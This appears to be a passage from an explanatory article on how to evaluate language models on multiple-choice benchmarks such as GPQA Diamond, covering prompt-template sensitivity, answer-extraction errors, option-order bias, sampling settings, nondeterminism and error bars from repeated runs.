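The difference was large for Gemma-2, a small Google model. Its log-likelihood scores on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When its replies were judged instead, its scores averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

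Although the paper doesn't point this out, log-likelihood scores between 25% and 90% can have a standard deviation of 28 points only if most of them lie near one end or the other. The low end, 25%, is chance level for four options, so most templates seem to have either worked or failed completely. This looks much more like a scoring method that breaks under certain templates than a model whose knowledge varies with the template.

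Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with two older models, and judging the replies reduced the standard deviation for those too, from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. This answers the objection that newer models have simply become better at coping with different prompts.

However, the comparison on the multiple-choice sets changed two things at once. Log-likelihood scoring uses no written reply, while the judge marks one. The drop in variation could come from letting the model write its answer, from having another model mark it, or from both. Marking the same written replies with both an ordinary text-matching pattern and the judge would separate the two effects.

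The paper reports a similar result for MATH, a set of maths problems with free-form answers, where careful rules for recognising equivalent expressions ranked the models almost as consistently as the judge did. This suggests that an evaluator who collects written replies and carefully extracts the answer letters can get most of the benefit of a judge without using one.

The rankings on GPQA Diamond were also less stable than the headline figures suggest. Rank correlation between pairs of templates (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.15 with log-likelihood and 0.90 with the judge. But the 0.15 covers four models, while the 0.90 covers all seven, including three stronger commercial ones that are easier to tell apart from the rest. For the same four models, the average with the judge was only 0.50.

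A model's average score can stay steady across prompt templates even when many of its answers change. Hua and colleagues had three students mark Gemma-2's written replies to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates. The replies were all correct or all incorrect on 26 of the questions (52%), compared with 86% of the easier ARC-Challenge questions. On the other 24 GPQA questions, Gemma-2 was correct under some templates and incorrect under others.

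GPQA is very hard for a model of that size, and a model that is half guessing presumably switches easily from one option to another when the wording changes. The gains and losses then roughly cancel in the average, as they did with the polite and commanding prompts in the Wharton report. So I think the paper is right about average scores, but its claim that wording has minimal impact on whether answers are correct is too strong.

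### Small models and frontier models in 2026

Newer work confirms that wording still matters for small models, though how much depends on the task. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested open models with one to eight billion parameters. One change moved the instruction ahead of the text, farther from the point where the model answers. This lowered the scores of all five main models by 6 to 47 points on two classification tasks, sorting news stories by topic and film reviews by sentiment.

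On ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, the same change raised or lowered scores by at most about six points, which the paper treats as no effect. Some of that difference will be chance, but six points would still change the ranking of many small models on a leaderboard.

They also found that larger models in this range did not reliably have steadier scores across prompts. The least steady of the ten they compared was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose ARC-Challenge score varied by 57 points. The test set-up probably explains this, because the software cut off replies to these prompts after 32 tokens, and a reasoning model may need hundreds to reach an answer.

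In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording the question itself, rather than the template around it, makes results vary more than repeating the same question does. Four models answered each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed.

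None of those three benchmarks was run as multiple choice, and none of the four models was a reasoning model. In a larger comparison on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the typical model answered 37% of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. Even so, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the original wording as on their averages over all wordings. The overall percentage in a preliminary result is therefore fairly safe, but a claim that the model "can answer" a particular question needs evidence from more than one wording.

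Reasoning had mixed effects on robustness to prompt wording when Faghih and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of six Qwen3 models. The share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording rose from 71% to 78% on school maths problems but fell from 52% to 41% on MMLU.

There is less evidence on stronger reasoning models, but it is mostly reassuring. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) tested three mid-sized open reasoning models with prompts that varied in wording, level of detail, position of the question and answer format, averaging eight runs per prompt. On GPQA, the standard deviation between prompts was 0.42 points for NVIDIA's own model, 0.59 for a Qwen3 model and 1.91 for the smaller gpt-oss model. Part of this small variation is due to chance.

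Even with a standard deviation of 1.91, two prompts picked at random would typically give scores two or three points apart, enough to reorder many of the leading models in the Vals AI table.

For the most recent frontier models too, rewording a prompt can change whether a model answers correctly but has little effect on average scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, has 136 groups of four prompts, made up of an original and three close variants. For the 12 best models, the originals and the variants were about equally hard. But when a model failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on only one prompt and solved the other three on all six attempts. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt, so some wordings seem to be harder for models in general.

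For a frontier model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond, prompt wording can change the result on only a few questions. A different template is unlikely to make a strong model score like a weak one, but it can easily change which of two strong models ranks first.

### When the software misreads an answer

Suppose a model works through the earlier question about two quantum states and correctly chooses 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, which is option A in the Inspect Evals version. The prompt template requires the response to end with "Answer:" and a letter, but the model puts the label in bold, so its last line is `**Answer:** A`. The software searches for "Answer:" followed by optional spaces and a letter from A to D. Because two asterisks separate the colon from the letter, the software extracts nothing and records a 0.

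A human reader would not notice the asterisks. If a model formats every answer this way, its score collapses and someone will investigate. If it does so only occasionally, the error is more dangerous because the score still looks plausible.

If the software fails to read a share f of the replies, counts them as wrong, and is equally likely to fail on right and wrong answers, then:

score = (1 − f) × true accuracy

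With f at 3%, a model whose true accuracy is 95% scores 92.2%, a loss of nearly three points, or about six questions in GPQA Diamond.

In practice failures may be concentrated among the right or the wrong answers. Suppose a model chose the right option on 188 of the 198 questions (94.9%), and the software could not read six of its replies. The published score depends on what those six contained and on how the evaluator counts them:

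| The six unread replies | Counted as wrong | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| All right answers | 91.9% | 94.8% |
| All wrong answers | 94.9% | 97.9% |

Leaving out replies the software couldn't read inflates the score of a model that fails to finish its answers to the hardest questions. If those replies are counted as wrong instead, and the software read every other reply correctly, the true score lies between the published score and that score plus the share of unread replies. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports accuracy both ways, over all 1,172 questions in ARC-Challenge and over only those it could score.

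Karmakar and Chatterjee found a much larger failure in their own software. Their five main models averaged 79.6% on ARC-Challenge when asked for just a letter, but only 14.2%, well below chance, when asked to think step by step first. The software gave credit only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter, so it would mark a step-by-step reply ending with the line "The correct answer is B" wrong even when B was correct.

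They then re-marked the same replies using a pattern that matched phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the average rose to 75.5%. In a second repair, they added "Final answer:" to each reply and made the model produce one letter, which gave 80.8%. Reasoning had made almost no difference, but a reader of the first result could have concluded that it severely harms small models' performance.

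A looser rule can do worse because it may pick up the wrong part of a reply. For example, a pattern that takes the first letter after "the answer is" will extract C from "the answer is clearly B". *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same replies to maths problems. A strict rule that looked for a fixed marker found 1,159 correct answers, and a rule that took the last number in the reply found 1,192. A loose rule found only 720, because it often took a number from the middle of the working instead of the final answer.

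These errors do not affect all models equally. *ABCD* (2026) used patterns based on the standard ones for MMLU-Pro. The first pattern found an answer in over 95% of replies from most models, but in only 70% to 80% of replies from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. Later patterns could find answers in some of the remaining replies, and the software picked a random option when a model gave no answer. An evaluator who used only the first pattern would have scored the DeepSeek models far too low.

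Extraction failures can also vary with the condition being tested. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a wrong hint in the prompt misled a model. In one run, the scoring software marked 154 of 400 replies correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent penalty of 38.5 points. All 800 answers were in fact right, which was discovered only because someone read the replies. The prompt had asked the model to cite its source, the software treated the citation as part of the answer, and the model cited more often when it saw the hint.

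One remedy is to have a second model find the letter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first checks the reply against a series of patterns, then asks GPT-4o mini which letter the reply chose, and uses the pattern result if that fails. Finding the letter is a narrower task than judging whether the reply is correct. A judge that sees the official answer can accept too many replies as correct, as *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) found when it compared a model judge with human markers on a multilingual version of MMLU. That study went back to extracting letters, which left 1.5% of 345,600 replies without a readable answer, with a rate of up to 4.2% for a single model.

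### Choosing a template and checking the marking

Most of these problems are cheap to catch on a test of 198 questions. A careful evaluator can work in this order:

1. Fix the main template and the extraction rule before seeing any scores. To compare the result with a published one, copy the template behind that score. GPQA's main set has 250 questions outside Diamond, and a couple of dozen of them are enough to show how a new model formats its answers.

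2. Run every model under two or three other templates as well, and publish all the results. Reporting only the best one inflates the score. If scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, as they did for the smaller gpt-oss, the best of five will be about 2.2 points above the average. An evaluator who was going to do several runs anyway can give some of them to the other templates at no extra cost.

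3. Save the full replies and read every one that the software marked wrong or could not read. A model that scores 95% leaves only about ten per run. Read a sample of those marked right too, since checking only the failures can only push the score up. If the extraction rule needs fixing, apply the new rule to every model's replies, not just those of the model that prompted the fix.

4. Publish the template, the extraction rule and the number of unread replies for each model, and state how the score counts them. With the saved replies, anyone who prefers another rule can mark the test again without paying for a new run.

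## Order and labels of the answer options

An evaluator can rescore saved replies under a new rule, but can't change the order in which the model saw the options. A model that is unsure of an answer may lean towards the first option, or towards the letter C, regardless of what that option says. If the right answers are spread unevenly across the letters, this bias raises or lowers the score. Uneven placement is an easy mistake to make with GPQA, because the software sets the order of the options. For example, a script that always listed the right answer first would make A correct for every question.

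### Telling position from letter

On an ordinary test, the first option is always labelled A. Moving the option texts while leaving the letters in place shows whether a model's choice follows the text. If it doesn't, the model may favour either the first position or the letter A. To find out which, an evaluator can leave the texts where they are and label them D, C, B, A from the top. A model that favours the first position will then answer D, and one that favours the letter A will pick the last option.

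The best-known early findings are from 2023 and cover models that are now long out of date. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% across benchmarks when they reordered the options. They suspected that this happens when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices, according to *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026).

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) recounts a study by Zheng and colleagues of how the answer letters affect models' choices. On 1,000 questions with a balanced answer key, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured C, at 32.3%. Moving the labels between positions made little difference. On MMLU, removing them cut the spread in GPT-3.5's accuracy across the four answer positions from 5.5 points to 1.0, so the letters caused most of its bias. Removing them left much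 of the bias in Falcon-7B-Instruct, whose spread fell only from 28.7 points to 13.7.

Removing the content from questions also isolates these habits. *ABCD* introduced NonsenseQA, a set of questions made of random words. Any steady preference among the answer options on these questions must come from the format or from the worked examples in the prompt.

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the options and found that every model they tested scored lower. Memorization of the published order would explain this better than position bias alone. MMLU already spreads its right answers over the four letters, so with position bias alone, a shuffle should help some models and hurt others. Shuffling is therefore also an easy check for contamination.

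### What has changed since 2023

The bias is smaller in stronger models but hasn't disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, 2026) ran MMLU four times per model, placing every right answer at A, then B, then C, then D. They measured the gap between each model's highest and lowest scores across the four runs.

With a plain request for an answer and no reasoning mode, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced it to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With about 14,000 questions per letter, even a gap of 3.6 points is far more than chance would produce.

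Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the Qwen model's gap to 56.9 points, perhaps because the examples' own answers favoured certain letters. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4's was 2.2. Evaluators working in another language can't assume that a model's English result will hold there.

Li and colleagues also say that models with a thinking mode have almost no position bias. On multiple-choice questions, they tested this with only two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with, so the claim is plausible but weakly supported.

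In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at low reasoning effort. They asked each model 1,700 questions with the answer options in eight orders. They also asked the same questions eight times with the options in their original order, because a model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same.

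No language model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 points across the eight orders, but individual answers changed much more. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol changed its answers to 170 questions, for a net gain of six correct answers. It lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and switched between wrong options on the other 52 questions.

Most of this instability occurred even when the order stayed fixed. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed its answer at least once on 46.3% of questions when the order stayed fixed and on 51.1% when it varied. Across the six language models, reordering raised this share by 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points. Without the fixed-order control, a reader would have attributed nearly all of the instability to order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), a study of models that also take images, makes the same correction by subtracting the rate of changed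 answers under a fixed order from the rate under reordering.

Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list directly instead of writing a reply, was steadier than all six language models when the order of the options stayed the same, but reordering them raised its rate of changed answers by about 26 points. So a model that gives the same answers in five identical runs may still be very sensitive to order.

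Song and colleagues also tested the models on GPQA Diamond. Across eight orders of the answer options, GPT-6.1-sol gave at least one wrong answer on 3.3% of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 44.9% for GLM-5.3-Flash. These figures include ordinary instability, which accounted for most of GLM's losses on the main question set.

### Why a score near 100% hides the bias

A model that can reliably answer a question picks the correct option wherever it appears. The order of the options can therefore affect only the questions that the model answers with low confidence, and a model scoring 96% has few of those.

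A model that knows 96% of the answers and always chooses A on the rest would choose A 28% of the time on a balanced test instead of 25%, or about 55 times in 198 questions instead of 50. When the options are shuffled randomly, the number of questions whose correct answer is A typically varies by about six, so an evaluator could miss even this extreme bias in the letter counts. The evaluator could look at just the wrong answers, but there would be only about six.

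Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, put a limit on how much can be visible. They ask each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option takes every position once, and define the flip rate as the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes. Every question that flips must include at least one wrong answer. With K options and an average accuracy A, therefore:

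flip rate ≤ K × (1 − A)

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond. At that score, at most 14.8% of the questions could flip, or 29 of the 198. At a score of 99%, the limit is 4%.

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the answer options in every possible order. It made 24,000 calls, all at temperature 0. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's basic accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. Below that range, effects that Tamba attributes to processing load outweighed the differences between subjects, and above it there were too few errors to analyse.

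The 95% limit probably depends on the size of the test. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, so if Tamba spread the 24,000 calls evenly, each model answered 50 questions per subject in every order. At 95% accuracy, 60 of those 1,200 answers would be wrong, and all 60 could come from three questions. A larger test might detect bias at higher scores. Tamba's advice still holds for a frontier model on MMLU, where finding no bias means that it was "not measurable", rather than that the model is unbiased.

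If a model's bias toward certain answer positions is too small to measure, it can't change an ordinary accuracy score much. But finding no such bias on an easy test is no evidence that the model will ignore position on harder questions or on questions of opinion.

### Questions with no right answer

Early tests of a model's values or dispositions often use multiple choice too, and the model may have no firm answer to outweigh the effect of an option's position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy, five times each. The models had to recommend a course of action, and there was no answer key. The software shuffled the options for every request, so a model that ignored order would have chosen each position about equally often.

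The arms-control questions had two options, to cooperate with an agreement or not. Most models leaned towards whichever came second:

| Model | Chose first option | Chose second option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| ERNIE 4.5-300B | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
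| GLM-4.7 | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50.1% | 49.9% |

OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, so these figures show how large the effect can be, not how the newest models behave.

Jensen and colleagues don't consider the skew a major concern. That is fair for their own averages, because shuffling largely cancels it. A quick test that always listed the options in the same order would have no such protection. GPT-5.2 recommended cooperation in about 56% of its answers. Let c₁ be its rate of cooperation when that option came first and c₂ the rate when it came second:

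(c₁ + c₂) / 2 = 0.56

(c₂ + 1 − c₁) / 2 = 0.618

Solving these gives about 44% for c₁ and 68% for c₂. The estimates are rough because the 56% weights every scenario equally and the 61.8% counts every answer once. Still, two testers could have reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5.2 usually favours arms control just because they listed two answer options in a different order.

The same model showed almost no lean toward either answer position on another set of questions, about whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons. It chose non-proliferation 99.9% of the time, and its answers split almost exactly evenly between the two answer positions. The ceiling effect therefore also occurs on questions that have no answer key.

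The order of the options may have mattered so much on arms control because neither option fit the answer the models would otherwise have given. When Jensen and colleagues reran a few prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control replies, and each time gave conditional cooperation as the alternative.

To support an early claim about a model's values, evaluators should ask every question with the options in both orders, or in all rotations if there are more than two. They should also publish the split of answers by position beside the result. If a preference reverses with the order, it is better to report no clear preference. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers drifted towards random choice after adjustment for order and labels.

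### Rotating the options

For a four-option question, rotation takes four requests. Here it is for the GPQA question about two quantum states, with invented replies:

| Order | A | B | C | D | Reply | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | A | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | B | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | A | 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | D | 10⁻⁴ |

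The right answer is 10⁻⁴, so the model scores 3 out of 4 on this question. The question also counts as a flip, because the model didn't choose the same option every time.

Now add three more questions whose right answers also start at A:

| Question | Letters chosen | Correct | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum states | A, B, A, D | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| Always the right option | A, B, C, D | 4 of 4 | No |
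| Always the letter A | A, A, A, A | 1 of 4 | Yes |
| Always the same wrong option | B, C, D, A | 0 of 4 | No |

Accuracy is 8 out of 16, or 50%, and the flip rate is 2 out of 4, also 50%. The two should be reported together because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as it does on the last question.

The flip rate doesn't show which letters the model favours. For that, Ok and colleagues take only the questions that flip and measure how unevenly their answers fall over the letters. In the example, those eight answers are six As, one B and one D. The standard deviation of the four shares (75%, 12.5%, 0% and 12.5%) is 29.3 points, which they call the positional skew. The standard deviation over all 16 answers is 14.7 points, exactly the flip rate times the skew:

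overall unevenness = flip rate × positional skew

A single bias score based on letter counts combines how often a model changes its answer when the options are reordered with how strongly it favors one letter in those cases. A model that flips on 40% of questions and chooses A for 34% of those answers has about the same overall unevenness as one that flips on 10% and chooses A for 60% of them, if the other letters share the rest equally. The first model is often unsure, while the second strongly favors A but only on a few questions.

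Ok and colleagues found this distinction in real models too. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), while the skew followed each model's general preference for certain letters. These figures come from log-likelihood scoring, so their sizes may not carry over to frontier models.

Averaging the marks over the rotations, as above, estimates what the model scores on a single request. Taking a majority vote of the four answers instead usually gives a higher score, so a voted score isn't comparable with other people's single-answer scores. In Song and colleagues' test, voting over eight orders added between 0.5 points for GPT-6.1-sol and 5.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

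### What it costs, and when one shuffle is enough

Rotating the options in all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond takes 792 calls instead of 198. Trying all 24 orders would take 4,752, and a ten-option question has over 3.6 million orders. Rotation seems a good substitute for trying every order. In a test of image questions, *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) found that combining the answers from five random orders gave an accuracy within 0.8 points of combining the rotations. The flip rate measured by rotation may be too low, because some questions may flip only in orders that rotation leaves out.

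An evaluator who already plans at least four runs can rotate the answer options without extra calls. Epoch AI's usual 16 runs, for example, would allow four for each rotation. Measuring how much of the flip rate comes from order does take extra calls, with the options kept in a fixed order. Three more calls on each of 50 questions, 150 in total, would give a rough estimate, provided that the evaluator compares flip rates on the same 50 questions.

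Rotating the order of the options doesn't remove the effect of their labels. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) balanced the order of options in questions about images, then tried 48 formats with different labels and punctuation. GPT-5.2-mini's score still ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. A comparison should therefore use the same labels for every model.

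One random shuffle is enough for an average score on a test with an answer key, unless the claim depends on a gap of a point or two. The software should shuffle each question separately, save the order and use it for every model. The right answers are then spread randomly across the letters, so position bias adds a little noise instead of pushing the score in one direction. The full rotation is worth running for small models, close rankings and claims about particular questions.

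## Sampling settings and repeated runs

A model can give different answers to an identical prompt, as happened in Song and colleagues' fixed-order runs. Some of this variation comes from the settings an evaluator sends with each request, and some comes from the provider's servers.

### Temperature, top-p, effort and output limit

Before each token of a reply, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature, T, enters when the software computes the probabilities. If zᵢ is the raw score of token i, then:

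pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a high one narrows them. Suppose a model is about to write its answer and gives the letters A, B, C and D raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Ignoring all other tokens, the chances of each letter are:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 1 | 61.0% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
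| 0.5 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time.

Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software starts with the most probable token and adds the next most probable until their probabilities total at least p, then drops the rest. In the example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.8 keeps A and B, which together have 83.5%, and drops the other two letters. A's chance then rises to 73%.

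Reasoning effort is usually set by choosing a named level, such as low, medium or high. Reasoning normally counts towards the output limit, so a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning produces no answer.

### What current models accept

Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature of some leading models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none", and GPT-6 Astra does not offer "none". The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra does, so evaluators can set its temperature, but only by turning off the reasoning that helps on hard questions. The same rule applies to token probabilities, so evaluators cannot score GPT-6 Astra by log-likelihood.

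Anthropic likewise tells developers to omit temperature and top-p for Claude Fable 5.2, whose thinking is always on. The older Claude Fable 5 is nearly as restrictive on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. It accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. A post that reports testing GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 "at temperature 0" must therefore be wrong about its set-up, perhaps because the testing software silently dropped the setting.

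The evaluator still controls reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels from "low" to "max", and Claude Fable 5.2 also has five. Defaults differ even within one company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the default as high for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing Fable with Opus at their default settings tests them at different levels. Models set to levels with the same name may still do different amounts of thinking, especially if they come from different companies.

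On GPQA Diamond, reasoning effort seems to matter little for the best models. GPT-6 Astra's two settings on Artificial Analysis' list scored only 0.2 points apart, though the test is too saturated to show much of a difference. *Humanity's First Exam* reports that extra reasoning helped far less on visual perception than on text and symbols, though its questions are not multiple-choice. More thinking can also make a model less steady, as it did for the Qwen3 models that Faghih and colleagues tested on MMLU.

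GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can both write up to 128,000 tokens per reply, which is ample for a multiple-choice question. But the evaluator's own software may set a much lower cap, like the 32-token limit that ruined the score of Karmakar and Chatterjee's reasoning model.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Where an API accepts temperature 0, identical requests at that setting still often produce different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to the way servers handle many users at once.

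Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

A provider's server groups incoming requests into batches. Each processor core can compute a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software may split a sum among several cores to use more of the processor. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions, which very slightly changes the tokens' raw scores. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which the evaluator cannot see or control.

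Thinking Machines reject the common explanation that repeated runs differ because processor cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. The computations that produce a reply don't depend on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time.

They also sent 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds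 to 42.

A model's wording can change without changing its answer. If the model replies with a single letter, these tiny changes affect the answer only when two letters are almost tied. A long chain of reasoning contains many more near-ties, and presumably a few of them can lead the model to choose another option.

In practice, a model's answers can change between runs even at temperature 0. When Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o 100 times on each GPQA Diamond question at that setting, for roughly a sixth of the questions it answered correctly in most attempts but not all.

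### What repeats can and cannot reduce

Running the test several times and averaging the results removes some of the noise in the score. To estimate how much, it helps to separate randomness in the model's answers from randomness in the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the test's creators could have written.

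Let x be the share of right answers that a model would give to one question over endless repeats. If x is 0.6, a single answer scores 1 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that mark is x(1 − x), or 0.24. For a test with n questions and K answers to each:

variance of the score = [Var(x) + (average of x(1 − x)) / K] / n

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. K divides only the variance that comes from the model's varying answers, while n divides both that variance and Var(x).

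Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly, so that x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one answer per question, the two add up to 1/4. With K answers the sum is 1/12 + 1/(6K), so repeating multiplies the variance by:

(1 + 2/K) / 3

Applied to the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, this gives:

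| Answers per question | Variance compared with one answer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 67% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 16 | 37.5% | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 34% | 2.1 points |

Repeating the same questions any number of times still leaves a third of the variance of a single run. Asking 198 questions four times each takes 792 requests and reduces the standard error to 2.5 points, whereas asking 792 different questions once each would reduce it to 1.8. An evaluator who treats the 792 repeated answers as separate questions will also calculate 1.8, which is too small. The right method is to average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error from the 198 averages.

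Four runs seem a reasonable default. In Miller's example, they halve the variance, and going from four to 16 removes only another eighth of the original variance. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If its replies averaged 10,000 tokens including the thinking, one run would cost about $100 and 16 runs about $1,600, or half that in the slower batch mode.

Difficulty is never spread so evenly, and a frontier model gets most GPQA questions right nearly every time. Two runs are enough to estimate roughly how much further runs would reduce the variance. If a model answers a question correctly with probability x, two answers to it receive different marks with probability 2x(1 − x). Half the share of questions whose mark changed therefore estimates the average of x(1 − x), which is the variance per question from the model's varying answers. Suppose a model scores 90% and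 its mark changes on 12 of the 198 questions. Half of 12/198 is 0.030, while the total variance per question is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The model's varying answers account for about a third of the variance, which is the most that repeated runs can remove.

All this assumes that we read the score as a measure of performance beyond these 198 questions, as people usually do. If an evaluator claims only that a model gets a certain share of these questions right, the choice of questions is no longer a source of error, and enough repeated runs will make the figure as precise as anyone wants.

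### Small differences between runs

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) found very little variation between runs. The team tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 practice questions about Scrum, a method of organising software teams. Of the questions, 591 had a single right option, 249 were true/false and 153 had several right options. The team ran each model five times with each of three prompts, using default settings.

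The standard deviation between runs was between 0.1 and 0.58 points, and the best and worst of five runs were never more than 1.6 points apart. The models' ranking never changed. The models were several points apart, so a single run would have been enough to rank them.

Scores vary more between runs on a shorter test, because chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Models that varied as little per question as they did on the Scrum exam would have standard deviations of about 0.2 to 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond. The real figures are probably higher, because GPQA is harder and answers to harder questions tend to be less stable.

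The spread between runs also doesn't reflect the uncertainty from the choice of questions. GPT-5 mini scored 92.4% with its best prompt, and its runs with that prompt had a standard deviation of 0.58 points. The standard error of one such run is about 0.84 points when it includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions. For DeepSeek, which scored 90.7%, this standard error is about 0.92 points, although the standard deviation between its runs was at most 0.34 points under any prompt. Error bars based only on repeated runs would therefore be far too short for DeepSeek.

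Repeated runs also don't expose an error that a model makes every time. One true/false question in the Scrum set reads "The Product Backlog might commit to a Product Goal." The official answer is false, because Scrum requires the commitment and "might" makes it optional. All three models answered true under all three prompts. Vilar and colleagues also found a question on which every model picked the same "wrong" option, but the question seems to be at fault, since the official Scrum guide supports both answers.

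### Why lowering the temperature is a poor remedy

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise from varying answers, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

Suppose a model answers a set of true/false questions with a single token each, and x is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model always picks its most probable answer, so a question it got right 60% of the time is right every time, and one it got right 40% of the time is always wrong. Every x becomes either 0 or 1, and Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

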